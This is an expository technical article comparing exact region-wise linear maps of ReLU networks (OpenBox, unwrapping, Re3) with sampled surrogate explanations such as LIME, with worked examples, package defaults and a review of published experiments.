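# Exact linear maps of ReLU networks and sampled local surrogates such as LIME

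## Two ways to explain one prediction with a linear formula

A neural network turns a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the entries on a loan application, into one or more scores. Training sets the weights inside the network, but a large network has so many that reading them explains little about why an input got a particular score. A common remedy is to explain one prediction at a time with a linear formula, which has one weight for each input feature, plus a constant. In a credit model, a positive weight on income means that a higher income raises the score, and the size of the weight is how much the score rises per unit of income.

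Two procedures can explain a prediction with a linear formula. The first applies to ReLU networks, a very common kind of neural network, and is exact. Near almost any input, a ReLU network is a linear formula plus a constant, and anyone who has the network's weights can compute that formula. The second procedure applies to any model. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the outputs. LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", is among the most widely used methods of this kind. For the same prediction, the weights in the two formulas can differ, even in sign.

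### ReLU networks and their regions

A ReLU network passes its input through layers of hidden units. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant to get a number z. It outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. This function, max(0, z), is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The last layer also takes weighted sums but does not apply the ReLU. In a classifier, the last layer's outputs are called logits, one score per class, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one.

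For a given input, every hidden unit is either on (it passes z through) or off (it outputs 0). *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) defines the input's activation pattern as the string of ones and zeros recording the states of all hidden units. The inputs that share a pattern make up an activation region. These regions fill the input space without overlapping.

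Each region is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents, though it may extend infinitely in some directions. The first layer's weighted sums are linear in the input, plus a constant. When the pattern is fixed, the units that are on pass their sums through unchanged and the others output zero, so the sums in every later layer are also linear in the input, plus a constant. The condition that a given unit is on, or that it is off, is therefore a linear inequality in the input. A network with N hidden units gives N inequalities, and the points that satisfy all of them form a convex polytope. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) proves the same for any activation function made of straight pieces, and uses the result to develop OpenBox, a method of extracting each region's formula.

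N hidden units have 2^N possible on/off patterns, but many of these do not occur for any input. Sudjianto and colleagues build a toy network with two inputs, a first hidden layer of two units and a second of four. Its six hidden units could form 64 patterns, but only 22 occur. When an input turns the first layer's first unit on and its second unit off, the second layer receives only one nonzero number. Its four units switch on when that number passes 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 respectively, so the last two cannot be on while the first two are off.

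Even so, there are a great many regions. Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020) recount in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* that the largest possible number grows polynomially with a network's width and exponentially with its depth. In trained networks the growth is typically polynomial in the number of units, but the degree of the polynomial is the number of inputs, which for images is often over a thousand. Nobody can list all the regions of such a network, but explaining one prediction requires only the region that contains the input.

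### The exact region map

The formula for that region comes from a simple substitution. Run the network once on the input x and note which units are on. For each hidden layer, write the states along the diagonal of a square matrix D, with 1 for on, 0 for off, and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying a layer's sums by D does exactly what ReLU does to them for this input. A network with two hidden layers computes

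f(x) = W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

where each W is a matrix of weights and each b a list of constants. With the D matrices in place of ReLU, this becomes

f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

and multiplying out gives

f(x) = W(x)x + b(x)

W(x) = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁

b(x) = W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃.

With more layers, the products get longer in the same way. W(x) and b(x) depend on x only through the activation pattern, so they stay constant across a whole region. Together they form the exact region map, which is strictly affine (linear plus a constant), though the literature mostly calls it "linear". Convolutions are already linear, and Sattelberg and colleagues note that the construction extends to other common layers, such as average and max pooling.

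W(x) is also the gradient of the logits with respect to the input. Differentiating W(x)x would normally produce an extra term for the change in W(x), but W(x) does not change inside a region, so that term is zero. Sattelberg and colleagues describe W(x) as the network's Jacobian, the table of all its partial derivatives, in which each row is the gradient of one output. Standard software computes W(x) by backpropagation, so the matrices don't have to be multiplied by hand. The constant term is then f(x) − W(x)x.

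A very small network will serve as the running example. It has one input, two hidden units and one output:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1).

The first unit switches on at 0 and the second at 1, which gives three regions.

| Inputs | First unit | Second unit | Exact region map |
|---|---|---|---|
| x < 0 | off | off | f(x) = 0 |
| 0 < x < 1 | on | off | f(x) = x |
| x > 1 | on | on | f(x) = 2 − x |

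The fourth pattern, with the second unit on and the first off, is impossible because x would have to be both above 1 and below 0. The graph is flat up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1, and falls for all larger x.

At x = 0.9 the matrix D has the diagonal (1, 0). The first unit contributes a slope of 1 and the second contributes nothing, so the exact region map is f(x) = x. At x = 1.1 both units are on, the slope is 1 − 2 = −1, the constant is 2, and the map is f(x) = 2 − x. The two inputs are only 0.2 apart and the network outputs 0.9 at both, but their exact weights have opposite signs. At x = 1 the two formulas give the same output, but the graph has a corner there and so no gradient. Software returns one of the two slopes by convention. Such boundary points take up no volume in the input space, so the map exists at almost every input.

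### Exact for logits, not for probabilities

The exact linear map for a region covers the network only up to the logits. The softmax then divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials, and the exponential function is curved everywhere. Chu and colleagues write the classifier within one region as F(x) = softmax(Ŵx + b̂). They call F piecewise linear, but strictly that describes only the softmax's input. Sudjianto and colleagues separate the two steps, using a linear predictor for each region and a link function that converts it into a probability.

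In the running example, suppose f is the logit of a two-class model, so that the probability of the positive class is p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)). Between x = 0 and x = 1, the logit has a constant slope of 1, so it has a single weight across the region. The slope of the probability is p(1 − p) times the slope of the logit, so it changes continuously with x, from 0.249 at x = 0.1 to 0.206 at x = 0.9.

Some statements about probabilities do follow exactly from the map. The logarithm of the ratio between two class probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so it is linear plus a constant inside each region. For the same reason, the points in a region where two classes tie lie on a flat surface. Only differences between the rows of W(x) affect the classification. If the rows for "coat" and "pullover" have equally large weights on a pixel, that pixel does not affect the choice between them,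 however prominent it looks in a picture of either row.

### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, state LIME as an optimisation problem. Take a model f, an input x and a family of simple models, and choose from the family the model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g).

L measures how badly g matches f on perturbed copies of x, and π gives more weight to copies closer to x. Ω penalises the complexity of g. When g is linear, as it nearly always is in practice, the result is a sampled surrogate. Its sampling neighbourhood is the distribution of the perturbed copies together with their weights.

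This statement leaves open how to perturb an input, how to measure distance and how simple the surrogate must be. Ribeiro and colleagues made these choices in their paper, but the software package they released uses somewhat different ones. The differences affect what a LIME explanation means, so the steps below describe the general idea first and then the package's behaviour.

LIME first chooses the features for its explanation, which can differ from the model's inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that nobody can understand an explanation with hundreds or thousands of contributing features, even if they can inspect every weight. They therefore describe the input with a short list of yes-or-no features. For text, each feature is whether a word is present. For an image, each feature is whether a superpixel, a patch of adjoining and similar pixels, is present. For a table of numbers, the LIME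 package divides each column into four bins at the quartiles of the training data, and each feature is whether a value falls in the same bin as the input's value. The choice of features limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of superpixels can explain.

LIME then perturbs the input by switching some of these features off. For text, the LIME package picks a random number of words and deletes every occurrence of each. For images, it hides each superpixel with probability one half. Ribeiro and colleagues greyed out the hidden superpixels. The package's code fills each one with its own average colour unless the user chooses another, although a comment in the same file describes the fill as the average colour of the whole image.

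LIME samples tabular data differently, and *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the full procedure. For each column, LIME picks one of the four bins at random with equal probability. It then draws a value from a truncated Gaussian, a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges, whose mean and spread come from the training data in that bin. The sampling doesn't use the input's own values, and it draws each column independently, so the samples don't preserve correlations between columns in the training data.

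LIME then runs the model on every perturbed copy and records the output. For a classifier, this is normally the probability of the class in question, so a default LIME explanation and an exact region map describe different outputs of the same network, even before sampling introduces any difference. These queries take most of the computing time. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain one random forest prediction using 5,000 perturbed copies, and about ten minutes to explain one prediction of Google's Inception image network.

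The package then weights each copy by exp(−D²/2ν²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and ν is the kernel width. The formula in the 2016 paper lacks the factor of 2, so for the same width, weights fall more slowly with distance in the software than in the paper's formula. D is measured between the lists of yes-or-no features, so a table row can have raw values close to the input's and still count as distant if it sits just across a bin boundary.

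The last two steps are feature selection and the fit. Ribeiro and colleagues select K features with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to exactly zero, and then fit those K by least squares. If the user asks for six features or fewer, the package's automatic setting instead adds them one at a time, choosing whichever most improves the fit. If the user asks for more, it fits all the features at once and keeps those with the largest weights. The package then fits the selected features by ridge regression, which is weighted least squares plus a penalty, here with a coefficient of 1, on the sum of the squared weights. Garreau and von Luxburg find that with 5,000 samples this penalty makes virtually no difference unless the kernel width is small. The package returns the weights and a score, R², for how well the linear model fits the perturbed copies.

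The main defaults, from the documentation and source code of LIME, are these (d is the number of columns in the table):

| | Tables | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | value in the input's quartile bin | superpixel intact | word present |
| Perturbed copies | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Distance | Euclidean | cosine | cosine, times 100 |
| Kernel width ν | 0.75·√d | 0.25 | 25 |
| Most features in the explanation | 10 | 100,000 (in effect, all) | 10 |

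These numbers are specific to one package. Captum, an interpretability library for PyTorch, also offers LIME, with a default of 50 perturbed copies. Two people who both report "the LIME explanation" of a prediction may therefore have used sample sizes that differ by a factor of a hundred.

Despite the "local" in LIME's name, its default neighbourhood for a table covers much of the range of the training data, and the weights only mildly favour rows that resemble the input. With four bins per column and d columns, a sample has one chance in 4^d of matching the input's bins in every column. For ten columns that is about one in a million, so a run of 5,000 samples will almost never contain a match apart from the original input, which the program always includes. With the documented kernel width, a sample that shares no bin with the input still has a weight of 0.41, against 1 for the input itself,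 whatever the number of columns. (Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as √(0.75d), which would make the weight 0.51.) For text and images, a copy with half its words or superpixels missing has a weight of about 0.50. A user who wants a narrower neighbourhood for a table can turn the bins off, but the program still centres its samples on the training mean unless the user sets another option to centre them on the input.

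A weight from this procedure describes the difference between two conditions, such as keeping a word and deleting it. In an example that comes with the LIME code, a random forest gives a newsgroup post a probability of 0.57 of being about atheism. The words "Host" and "NNTP", both from the message header, have weights of 0.14 and 0.12, so deleting both should lower the probability to about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31. An entry of W(x) is instead the rate at which a logit changes with one raw input, as long as x stays in its region.

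### One prediction, two sets of weights

The running example is small enough to work out what both procedures return. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 3, so the quartile boundaries are 0, 1 and 2. To avoid the softmax, we apply LIME directly to the output f, as we would for a regression model.

Garreau and von Luxburg derive a formula for the weights that default LIME approaches as the number of samples grows. When all samples count equally, the formula gives the average output inside the input's bin minus the average output outside it. With only one feature, this holds for any kernel width, because every sample outside the bin is at the same distance from the input. The averages of f over the four bins, from left to right, are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. For x = 0.9, the average is 0.5 inside the bin and 0 over the other three, so LIME gives "x is between 0 and 1" a weight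 of +0.5. For x = 1.1, the same calculation gives "x is between 1 and 2" a weight of +0.5.

The exact region maps have slopes of +1 and −1 at these two points, while LIME gives both points the same positive weight. All of these values are calculated correctly, and LIME's bins explain only part of the difference. If a user removes the bins and fits a straight line to samples scattered around 0.9, the slope falls between −1 and +1, depending on how widely the samples are scattered. If the two methods give different weights for the same prediction, what does each one describe?

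## The case for reading off the exact map

Advocates of reading the exact region map off the weights base their case on the fact that it is the formula that turned a particular input into its logits. A sampled surrogate is a separate function fitted afterwards to the network's outputs, and Chu and colleagues object that nothing guarantees it behaves as the network does. A surrogate can match the outputs fairly well and still give weight to features that have no effect on the network near the input.

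In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) tested LIME on a function simple enough for the right answer to be known. It has six inputs, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. If x₆ is zero or below, the output is x₁ + x₂. If x₆ is above zero, the output is x₃ + x₄. x₅ never affects the output. They hold that the important features for a prediction are those with nonzero weights in the input's own region, so when x₆ is negative, an explanation should rank x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅. Over 50 runs, LIME with its default settings put the correct features in its top two places 53% of the time. A global method, which ranks the features the same way for every input, did so 50% of the time.

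The width of LIME's default neighbourhood largely explains this. With six columns, the default kernel puts about 52% of the weight on samples from the input's side of the switch and 48% on the rest, so features from the unused formula get almost as much weight as features from the one in use. The function also jumps at x₆ = 0, which a ReLU network cannot do because its output is continuous, so the 53% is a poor guide to LIME's error rate on real networks. But the example does show that a default surrogate can credit features that play no part in the prediction.

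### Exactness and consistency

Chu and colleagues turn the objection into two requirements for an explanation. The first is exactness, which means the explaining model is mathematically equivalent to the network. This is the strictest form of faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes. The second is consistency, which means similar inputs get similar explanations. This is a form of stability, which is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly or someone reruns the method.

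Region maps meet the first requirement for the logits, but they are consistent only within a region. In the running example, the network's slope changes sign between 0.9 and 1.1, so any exact explanation must change sign too. The two requirements therefore conflict wherever neighbouring regions have very different maps. Chu and colleagues claim only "group-wise" consistency for their method, meaning that all inputs in one region get the same explanation. This is more useful the more often similar inputs share a region.

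### How OpenBox works

OpenBox runs a trained network on each training input and records the activation pattern. If the pattern is new, OpenBox multiplies out the region's weights and constant and stores them with the inequalities that define the region. The result is a list of all the regions that contain training data, each with its exact map. If a later input lands in a region that is not on the list, the user adds that region in the same way.

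OpenBox does not try to find regions without data, and for most networks it could not. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that just counting a network's regions is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer, so no known algorithm can do it in polynomial time.

The work for each input is small. Chu and colleagues measure it in multiplications. If layer l has n_l units, with the input as layer 1 and the output as layer L, then finding the pattern takes

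n₂n₁ + n₃n₂ + … + n_{L−1}n_{L−2}

multiplications, and computing the map takes

(n₃n₂ + n₄n₃ + … + n_L n_{L−1})(n₁ + 1).

One network in the OpenBox paper has 784 inputs, hidden layers of eight and two units, and two outputs. Finding an image's activation pattern takes 6,288 multiplications, and computing the map takes another 15,700. A LIME explanation with the package's default of 1,000 perturbed images would take about 6.3 million multiplications just to run the network. Even if all 8,000 training images had different patterns, OpenBox could process them all with about as many multiplications as LIME would use to run the network for 28 explanations.

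### Using the boundaries

The map describes what the network does inside a region, but not why the input belongs to that region. OpenBox explains this using the region's boundaries. At each boundary, one hidden unit's sum z equals zero. Inside the region, z has its own weights on the input features, which a user can inspect like a logit's. Chu and colleagues call these weights polytope boundary features. Many of the inequalities that define a region are redundant, and OpenBox removes these first. In the running example, the region above 1 satisfies both x > 0 and x > 1, but only x > 1 is needed.

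Chu and colleagues tried this on networks that classify pictures of clothing. In a network that distinguishes ankle boots from bags, the main region has two boundaries, each requiring a different unit to be on. One unit's weights look like a boot and the other's look like a bag. The region contains 3,991 of the 4,000 training boots and 3,997 of the 4,000 training bags. The other nine boots are in a second region and the other three bags are in a third. Because nearly all the images are in one region, the network is for practical purposes a single linear classifier followed by a softmax, and the boundary explanation, though correct, hardly distinguishes one image from another.

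They had trained that network with a constraint that kept its weights non-negative and mostly zero, because exact maps can be hard to read. For an ordinary network that separates coats from pullovers, the exact weights formed a cluttered picture. Under the constraint, the weights highlighted the collar and breast of coats and the shoulders of pullovers, and test accuracy fell only from 86.8% to 86.7%. The same constraint cut the accuracy of logistic regression from 83.9% to 69.8%. The constraint is useful to someone who is about to train a network, but it doesn't make the exact weights of an existing network easier to read.

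Readable weights can also help explain errors. One constrained network mistook a boot for a bag, and the weights showed that the boot covered pixels in the upper left corner, an area typical of bags.

### OpenBox against LIME

The main comparison dates from 2018 and uses Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28 greyscale pictures of clothing. Chu and colleagues trained one ordinary network to tell ankle boots from bags and another to tell coats from pullovers, each with 784 inputs, hidden layers of eight and two units, and two outputs. Ten hidden units could form 1,024 on/off patterns, but they found only 78 in the boots-and-bags network and 23 in the other. Each task had 6,000 test images, which LIME could not process within 24 hours, so the team sampled 600 at random for each task.

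In a test of exactness, OpenBox's local classifier gave the same probability as the network for every image. LIME's linear model was somewhat off for boots and bags and far off for coats and pullovers, and some of its "probabilities" fell outside the range from 0 to 1.

Chu and colleagues measured consistency by finding each image's nearest neighbour and computing the cosine similarity between the two images' explanations, which is 1 when the two sets of weights point in the same direction. OpenBox scored exactly 1 on about half the images. They sorted each method's scores separately before plotting them, and LIME's curve was lower throughout. This shows that LIME's scores were lower as a group, but not that LIME did worse on every image.

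OpenBox multiplies the network's own matrices and applies the network's own softmax, so only a programming error could have prevented an exact match. LIME had a harder task because it fitted a straight line to the probabilities, without a softmax. A straight line can give impossible probabilities even when there is only one region, so such values don't show that LIME has mixed several regions together. For example, if a model has one input x and its logit is x, the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−x)). When the samples are spread evenly from −6 to 6, the best straight line reaches 1.18 at one end and −0.18 at the other.

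Chu and colleagues attribute LIME's larger errors on coats and pullovers to a more complicated decision boundary. That may be right, but a greater number of regions cannot be the reason, because the coats-and-pullovers network has 23 regions and the other network has 78. Fitting LIME to the logits and then applying the softmax would have been more informative. Chu and colleagues also do not report LIME's settings, including the number of perturbed copies, the neighbourhood and the choice between pixels and superpixels, so readers cannot tell how much of the error a better configuration would have removed.

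The consistency result depends on the small number of regions. With 23 or 78 patterns shared among thousands of images, an image and its nearest neighbour often have the same pattern, and OpenBox then scores 1 automatically. In larger networks, where almost every input can have its own pattern, that advantage largely disappears.

A third experiment is better evidence, because OpenBox could have done worse than LIME. Chu and colleagues set the pixels with the largest weights in each explanation to zero and ran the network again. If those pixels matter, the prediction should change a lot. Zeroing OpenBox's pixels changed the average probability more than zeroing LIME's did and flipped more labels, on both tasks and for every number of pixels they tried.

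The explanation given for OpenBox's lead over LIME has more to do with the softmax than with regions. The lead was larger on boots and bags, where most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Perturbing such an image hardly changes the probability, so LIME has little to fit, while the logit can still change a lot. This experiment also used the constrained networks, in which nearly all the training images share one region. If the perturbed images also stay in that region, a linear fit to enough of their logits recovers the exact weights. (OpenAPI, a later method, relies on this and shrinks the neighbourhood until it fits inside one region.) The experiment is good evidence for explaining logits instead of saturated probabilities, but weaker evidence that the exact map beats a well-designed surrogate.

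### From one prediction to a table of models

In 2020, Sudjianto and colleagues extended the idea from single predictions to whole models. Their procedure, which they call unwrapping, passes the training data through the network and collects the activation patterns, much as OpenBox does. It then puts the maps in a table with one linear model per row. Each row lists the number of training inputs in the region, the average and spread of their true outcomes, and that linear model's accuracy in the region and on the full training set.

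The method is intended for banks, which have to show that the variables in a credit model affect its predictions in the expected direction. Sudjianto and colleagues extracted the exact linear maps from a home-lending network with 55 predictors and two hidden layers of five units each. The network had 62 regions, and the largest held 2,303 loans, about 35% of the training set. The weights matched lenders' expectations, with higher credit scores lowering the predicted risk of default and larger loans relative to the property's value raising it.

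The table also shows how little this network departs from a linear model. Sudjianto and colleagues measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. The whole network scored 0.848 on the training data, and the linear model from the largest region scored 0.834 when applied to all the same loans.

LIME has no equivalent of this check. An auditor could run it on every loan, but each of the thousands of estimates would have its own sampling error. The table covers every training loan without sampling error. Sudjianto and colleagues also cite an attack that hides a model's bias from LIME and from SHAP, a method that uses game theory to divide a prediction among the features. The attack works because perturbed copies often look unlike real data, so a dishonest developer can build a model that makes fair predictions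 on the copies but discriminates against real applicants. Reading the map at a real applicant's data involves no perturbed copies.

The drawback of the table is its length. Sudjianto and colleagues report these figures for their examples:

| Data | Training rows (approx.) | Hidden layers | Regions | Regions with one row or one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home lending | 6,600 | 5, 5 | 62 | 23% |
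| Boston house prices | 400 | 20, 20 | 155 | 53% |
| Two concentric circles | 1,600 | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 530 | 85% |
| FICO credit data | 7,900 | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 7,423 | 98% |

Nobody can review 7,423 linear models by eye. Sudjianto and colleagues suggest plotting the weights of many regions together. If a feature's weight is large and has the same sign in every region, its effect is consistent. If the signs are mixed, the effect depends on the feature's own value or on the values of other features.

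Sudjianto and colleagues also call the maps in very small regions unreliable. A map describes the network exactly whether its region contains a thousand training rows or none, but a map with 35 weights and only one row of data behind it is very weak evidence about borrowers. They want both to describe the network and to learn about borrowers, so they merge similar regions and fit new linear models to the data in each group. The merged models are easier to review, but they are no longer the formulas that the network applies.

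### Re3

The most recent version of the approach returns to single predictions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026) present ReLU Region Reasoning (Re3), which computes the exact region map for one input at a time. They contrast it with OpenBox, which they mistakenly describe as enumerating every region. OpenBox computes maps only for regions where it finds data, and its calculation for one input is the same as Re3's. Re3 adds tools that trace how much each feature and hidden unit contributes, measure how close an input is to the edge of its region, and average the contributions over a dataset.

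Re3 reports contributions to the logits and to the probabilities, but only the logit contributions are exact. A feature's contribution to the logit is its weight times its value, and these contributions and the constant add up to the logit. For probabilities, Re3 also multiplies by the slope of the softmax at the input, which is accurate only for small changes. In the running example at x = 0.9, the contribution to the logit is 0.9 and the probability is 0.711. The slope of the softmax there is 0.206, so the contribution to the probability is 0.185. But lowering x to 0 reduces the probability by 0.211, even though x stays in the same region.

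Barua and colleagues compared Re3 with LIME and SHAP on five tabular datasets. For each method, they ranked the features by average contribution over the test set and measured how well the rankings agreed, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. To measure stability, they explained 15 test inputs from each dataset 50 times with different random seeds and computed the same correlation between runs. These are the results for their deepest network, which has hidden layers of 16, 8 and 4 units:

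| Dataset | Features | Re3 and LIME agree | Re3 and SHAP agree | LIME across reruns | SHAP across reruns | Re3 across reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Wheat seeds | 7 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Phone motion sensors | 6 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Diabetes survey | 16 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Spam email | 57 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 1.00 |

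Re3 has no random step, so its perfect scores in the last column are as certain in advance as OpenBox's exact match. The LIME column is more informative. On the spam data, two runs of LIME on the same email ranked the features in almost unrelated orders. Barua and colleagues also counted 648 changes in the top-ranked feature over 750 explanations, so the instability was not limited to the unimportant features among the 57. Anyone who used LIME this way to tell a customer the main reason for a decision would often give a different reason after a rerun.

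Barua and colleagues present the agreement with LIME and SHAP as support for Re3. This fits poorly with the rest of the case, because if surrogates are unreliable, matching them proves little. The exact map doesn't need this support anyway, since it follows from the weights by algebra. The agreement is also between averages over a test set. Two methods can both rank petal width first on average and still disagree on a particular flower, even about the sign of a weight.

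In Re3's spam experiment, the test emails fell into 507 of the deepest network's regions, and 235 of those regions contained no training emails. A table built from training data, like those Sudjianto and colleagues make, would have no row for these 235 regions, but Re3 computes the map when the email arrives.

A user can also calculate from the map exactly how a logit would change if, for example, one measurement were larger, provided the input stays in its region. Barua and colleagues estimated each Iris flower's distance to the nearest boundary, with the measurements scaled to a standard deviation of 1. In the deepest network, the median distance was 0.109, and only 2 of the 30 test flowers were far enough from a boundary to stay in their regions under any change of size 0.5. These figures are approximate because the formula divides a unit's sum by the size of that unit's own weights. This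 gives the true distance in the input space for the first hidden layer, but for later layers it gives a distance in the previous layer's outputs. A user can avoid relying on these distances by running the network on the altered input and checking whether the activation pattern has changed. If it has, the user needs the map of the new region.

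## The case for fitting a linear model to samples

Advocates of sampling say that the exact map is correct but seldom what people want from an explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues have in mind a doctor deciding whether to act on a model's diagnosis, or a team choosing which of two models to deploy. These people may not have the model's weights, and one of the team's models may not be a neural network. LIME only has to run the model, so it can explain a network and a random forest in the same terms and let a user compare them.

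The exact map also gives weights only for the model's own inputs. One model that Ribeiro and colleagues explain is a random forest whose input is the average of the word2vec vectors for the words in a product review. These vectors are lists of numbers that another program has learned for each word. A weight on the 40th number in that average would mean nothing to a reader, but LIME reports weights for the words themselves.

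Deleting a word or hiding part of a photograph is a large change that usually moves the input out of the region where a ReLU network's exact map holds. In the running example, the region around x = 0.9 ends at 1. At x = 1.9, the exact map for that region gives 1.9, but the network outputs 0.1. A straight line fitted to samples spread evenly from −0.1 to 1.9 has a slope of only 0.14. Its root-mean-square error over that range is 0.28, against 0.70 for the exact map. The fitted line has the wrong slope at 0.9, but it approximates the network better when x changes by as much as 1.

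### The original experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME could expose a bad model. They trained a classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. They then showed 10 of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No group saw a different kind of explanation, so the result doesn't show that LIME was better than the alternatives.

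Another test did compare LIME with a simpler method, which deletes the most influential words one by one. It used two versions of a text classifier that separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The first was right on 94.0% of held-out posts but only 57.3% of pages from religious and atheist websites. The second, trained after the team had removed many misleading words, scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Crowd workers had to pick the version that would do better in the real world, using only explanations of a few posts. Most picked correctly with LIME. They also did well with the simpler method, but not as well as with LIME.

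To measure how faithful explanations are to a model, Ribeiro and colleagues needed models whose important features they already knew. They trained a logistic regression and a decision tree on 2,000 book reviews, and another pair on 2,000 DVD reviews, with each model using at most ten words for any one review. Each explanation method then named up to ten words for each of the 400 test reviews and was scored on the share of the model's own words it found. LIME, with 15,000 perturbed copies per review, averaged over 90% for both types of model on both sets. The method that removes words one at a time did much worse on the trees, because removing a single word often leaves a tree's output unchanged, whereas LIME removes many words at once.

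The score measures only whether LIME found the right words, not how accurate their weights were. The test also did not compare LIME with the exact derivative of each model. Reading off the logistic regression's weights would have found every word, but the decision tree's derivative would have found none, which is one of the better arguments for sampling.

### Models whose gradient is zero

A decision tree divides the input space into boxes and outputs a constant in each. A random forest averages many trees, so it is also constant within small boxes. The exact linear formula for any input therefore gives every feature a weight of zero and has a constant equal to the prediction. It is perfectly faithful inside the box, but its weights don't show the user which features influenced the prediction. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) call such weights mathematically consistent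 but useless, and recommend a wider neighbourhood or an explanation made of rules.

Suppose a model outputs 1 when x is above 1 and 0 otherwise. At x = 0.9 the gradient is zero, and so is the slope of a line fitted to samples between 0.85 and 0.95. If the samples run from 0.4 to 1.4, some land beyond the jump and the slope is 1.44, which correctly indicates that a higher x can raise the output. Averaging the gradient over the same range would still give zero, because the gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) point out in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* that for random forests, methods that average gradients return zero for every feature, while LIME does not.

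The argument is weaker for ReLU networks, which are continuous and usually have nonzero slopes, but they can also have flat regions. In the running example, the exact weight is zero at x = −0.1, although the output starts to rise once x passes 0.

A surrogate fitted over a wide region can also reflect model behavior that has little to do with the input. Garreau and von Luxburg show this for tabular LIME on models that are constant within boxes. For example, two features with four bins each give 16 cells, and a model could output 1 in one cell and 0 in the other 15. With the documented kernel width, their formula gives each feature a weight of 0.34 for an input in the cell where the model outputs 1. For an input that shares that cell's bin on the first feature but is three bins away on the second, the first feature still gets a weight of 0.22, even though the model is constant around that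 input. The kernel counts how many bins differ and ignores how far apart they are. Garreau and von Luxburg consider this a flaw, though they expect it to be less visible with many features, where such alignments are rarer.

### What LIME's weights measure

If the model is itself linear, its slopes are known and nothing is lost by looking at a wide neighbourhood, so any difference between LIME's weights and the slopes must come from LIME. For default tabular LIME without feature selection, Garreau and von Luxburg prove that with enough samples the weight on feature j approaches

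β_j = λ_j · (m_in − m_out).

Here λ_j is the model's slope for that feature, m_in is the average sampled value in the input's bin, and m_out is the average of that value over the other bins. The result does not depend on the kernel width.

Suppose the training values of a feature are spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the slope is 1. The four bins have averages of −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. For an input of 1, LIME's weight is 2.5 minus the average of the other three, or 3.33. For an input of −1, it is −3.33. The slope is the same at both inputs, but the weight is negative at −1 because the bin just below zero has a lower average output than the other three bins combined. With five bins, both inputs fall in the middle bin, whose average is 0. The average of the other four bins is also 0, so the weight is zero however steep the slope is. Garreau and von Luxburg object that changing the number of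 bins should not erase a feature that matters.

The kernel width does matter in a simplified version of LIME that Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) studied earlier in *Explaining the Explainer*, which weights each sample by its actual distance from the input instead of by the number of matching bins. They used it to explain the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, which ignores its other eight features. With a kernel width of 1, LIME's weights on x₁ and x₂ were about 11.4 and −4.1, and the other eight were zero apart from sampling noise. With a width of 0.53, the weight on x₂ also disappeared. Each weight is proportional to the corresponding partial derivative, but the factor differs between features, so a larger LIME weight doesn't imply a steeper slope.

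The theory also gives LIME's users some assurances. If a model never uses a feature, that feature's weight tends to zero as the number of samples grows, even if the model is nonlinear. This applies to x₅ in Amoukou and Brunel's test function, but not to x₃ and x₄, which the function uses on one side of its switch. Explanations are also additive, so LIME's weights for a random forest are the average of its weights for the individual trees, apart from sampling noise.

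For images, Garreau and Mardaoui find a simpler formula. If the model is linear in the pixels, the weight on superpixel j approaches

β_j = Σ λ_u (ξ_u − ξ̄_u), summed over the pixels u in the superpixel,

where λ_u is the model's weight on pixel u, ξ_u is the pixel's value, and ξ̄_u is its value after LIME hides the superpixel. If LIME hides superpixels by painting them black, ξ̄_u is zero, and the formula is the sum of weight times value. These are the same contributions that someone with the exact map would calculate, added up over patches, so for a linear model the two approaches agree.

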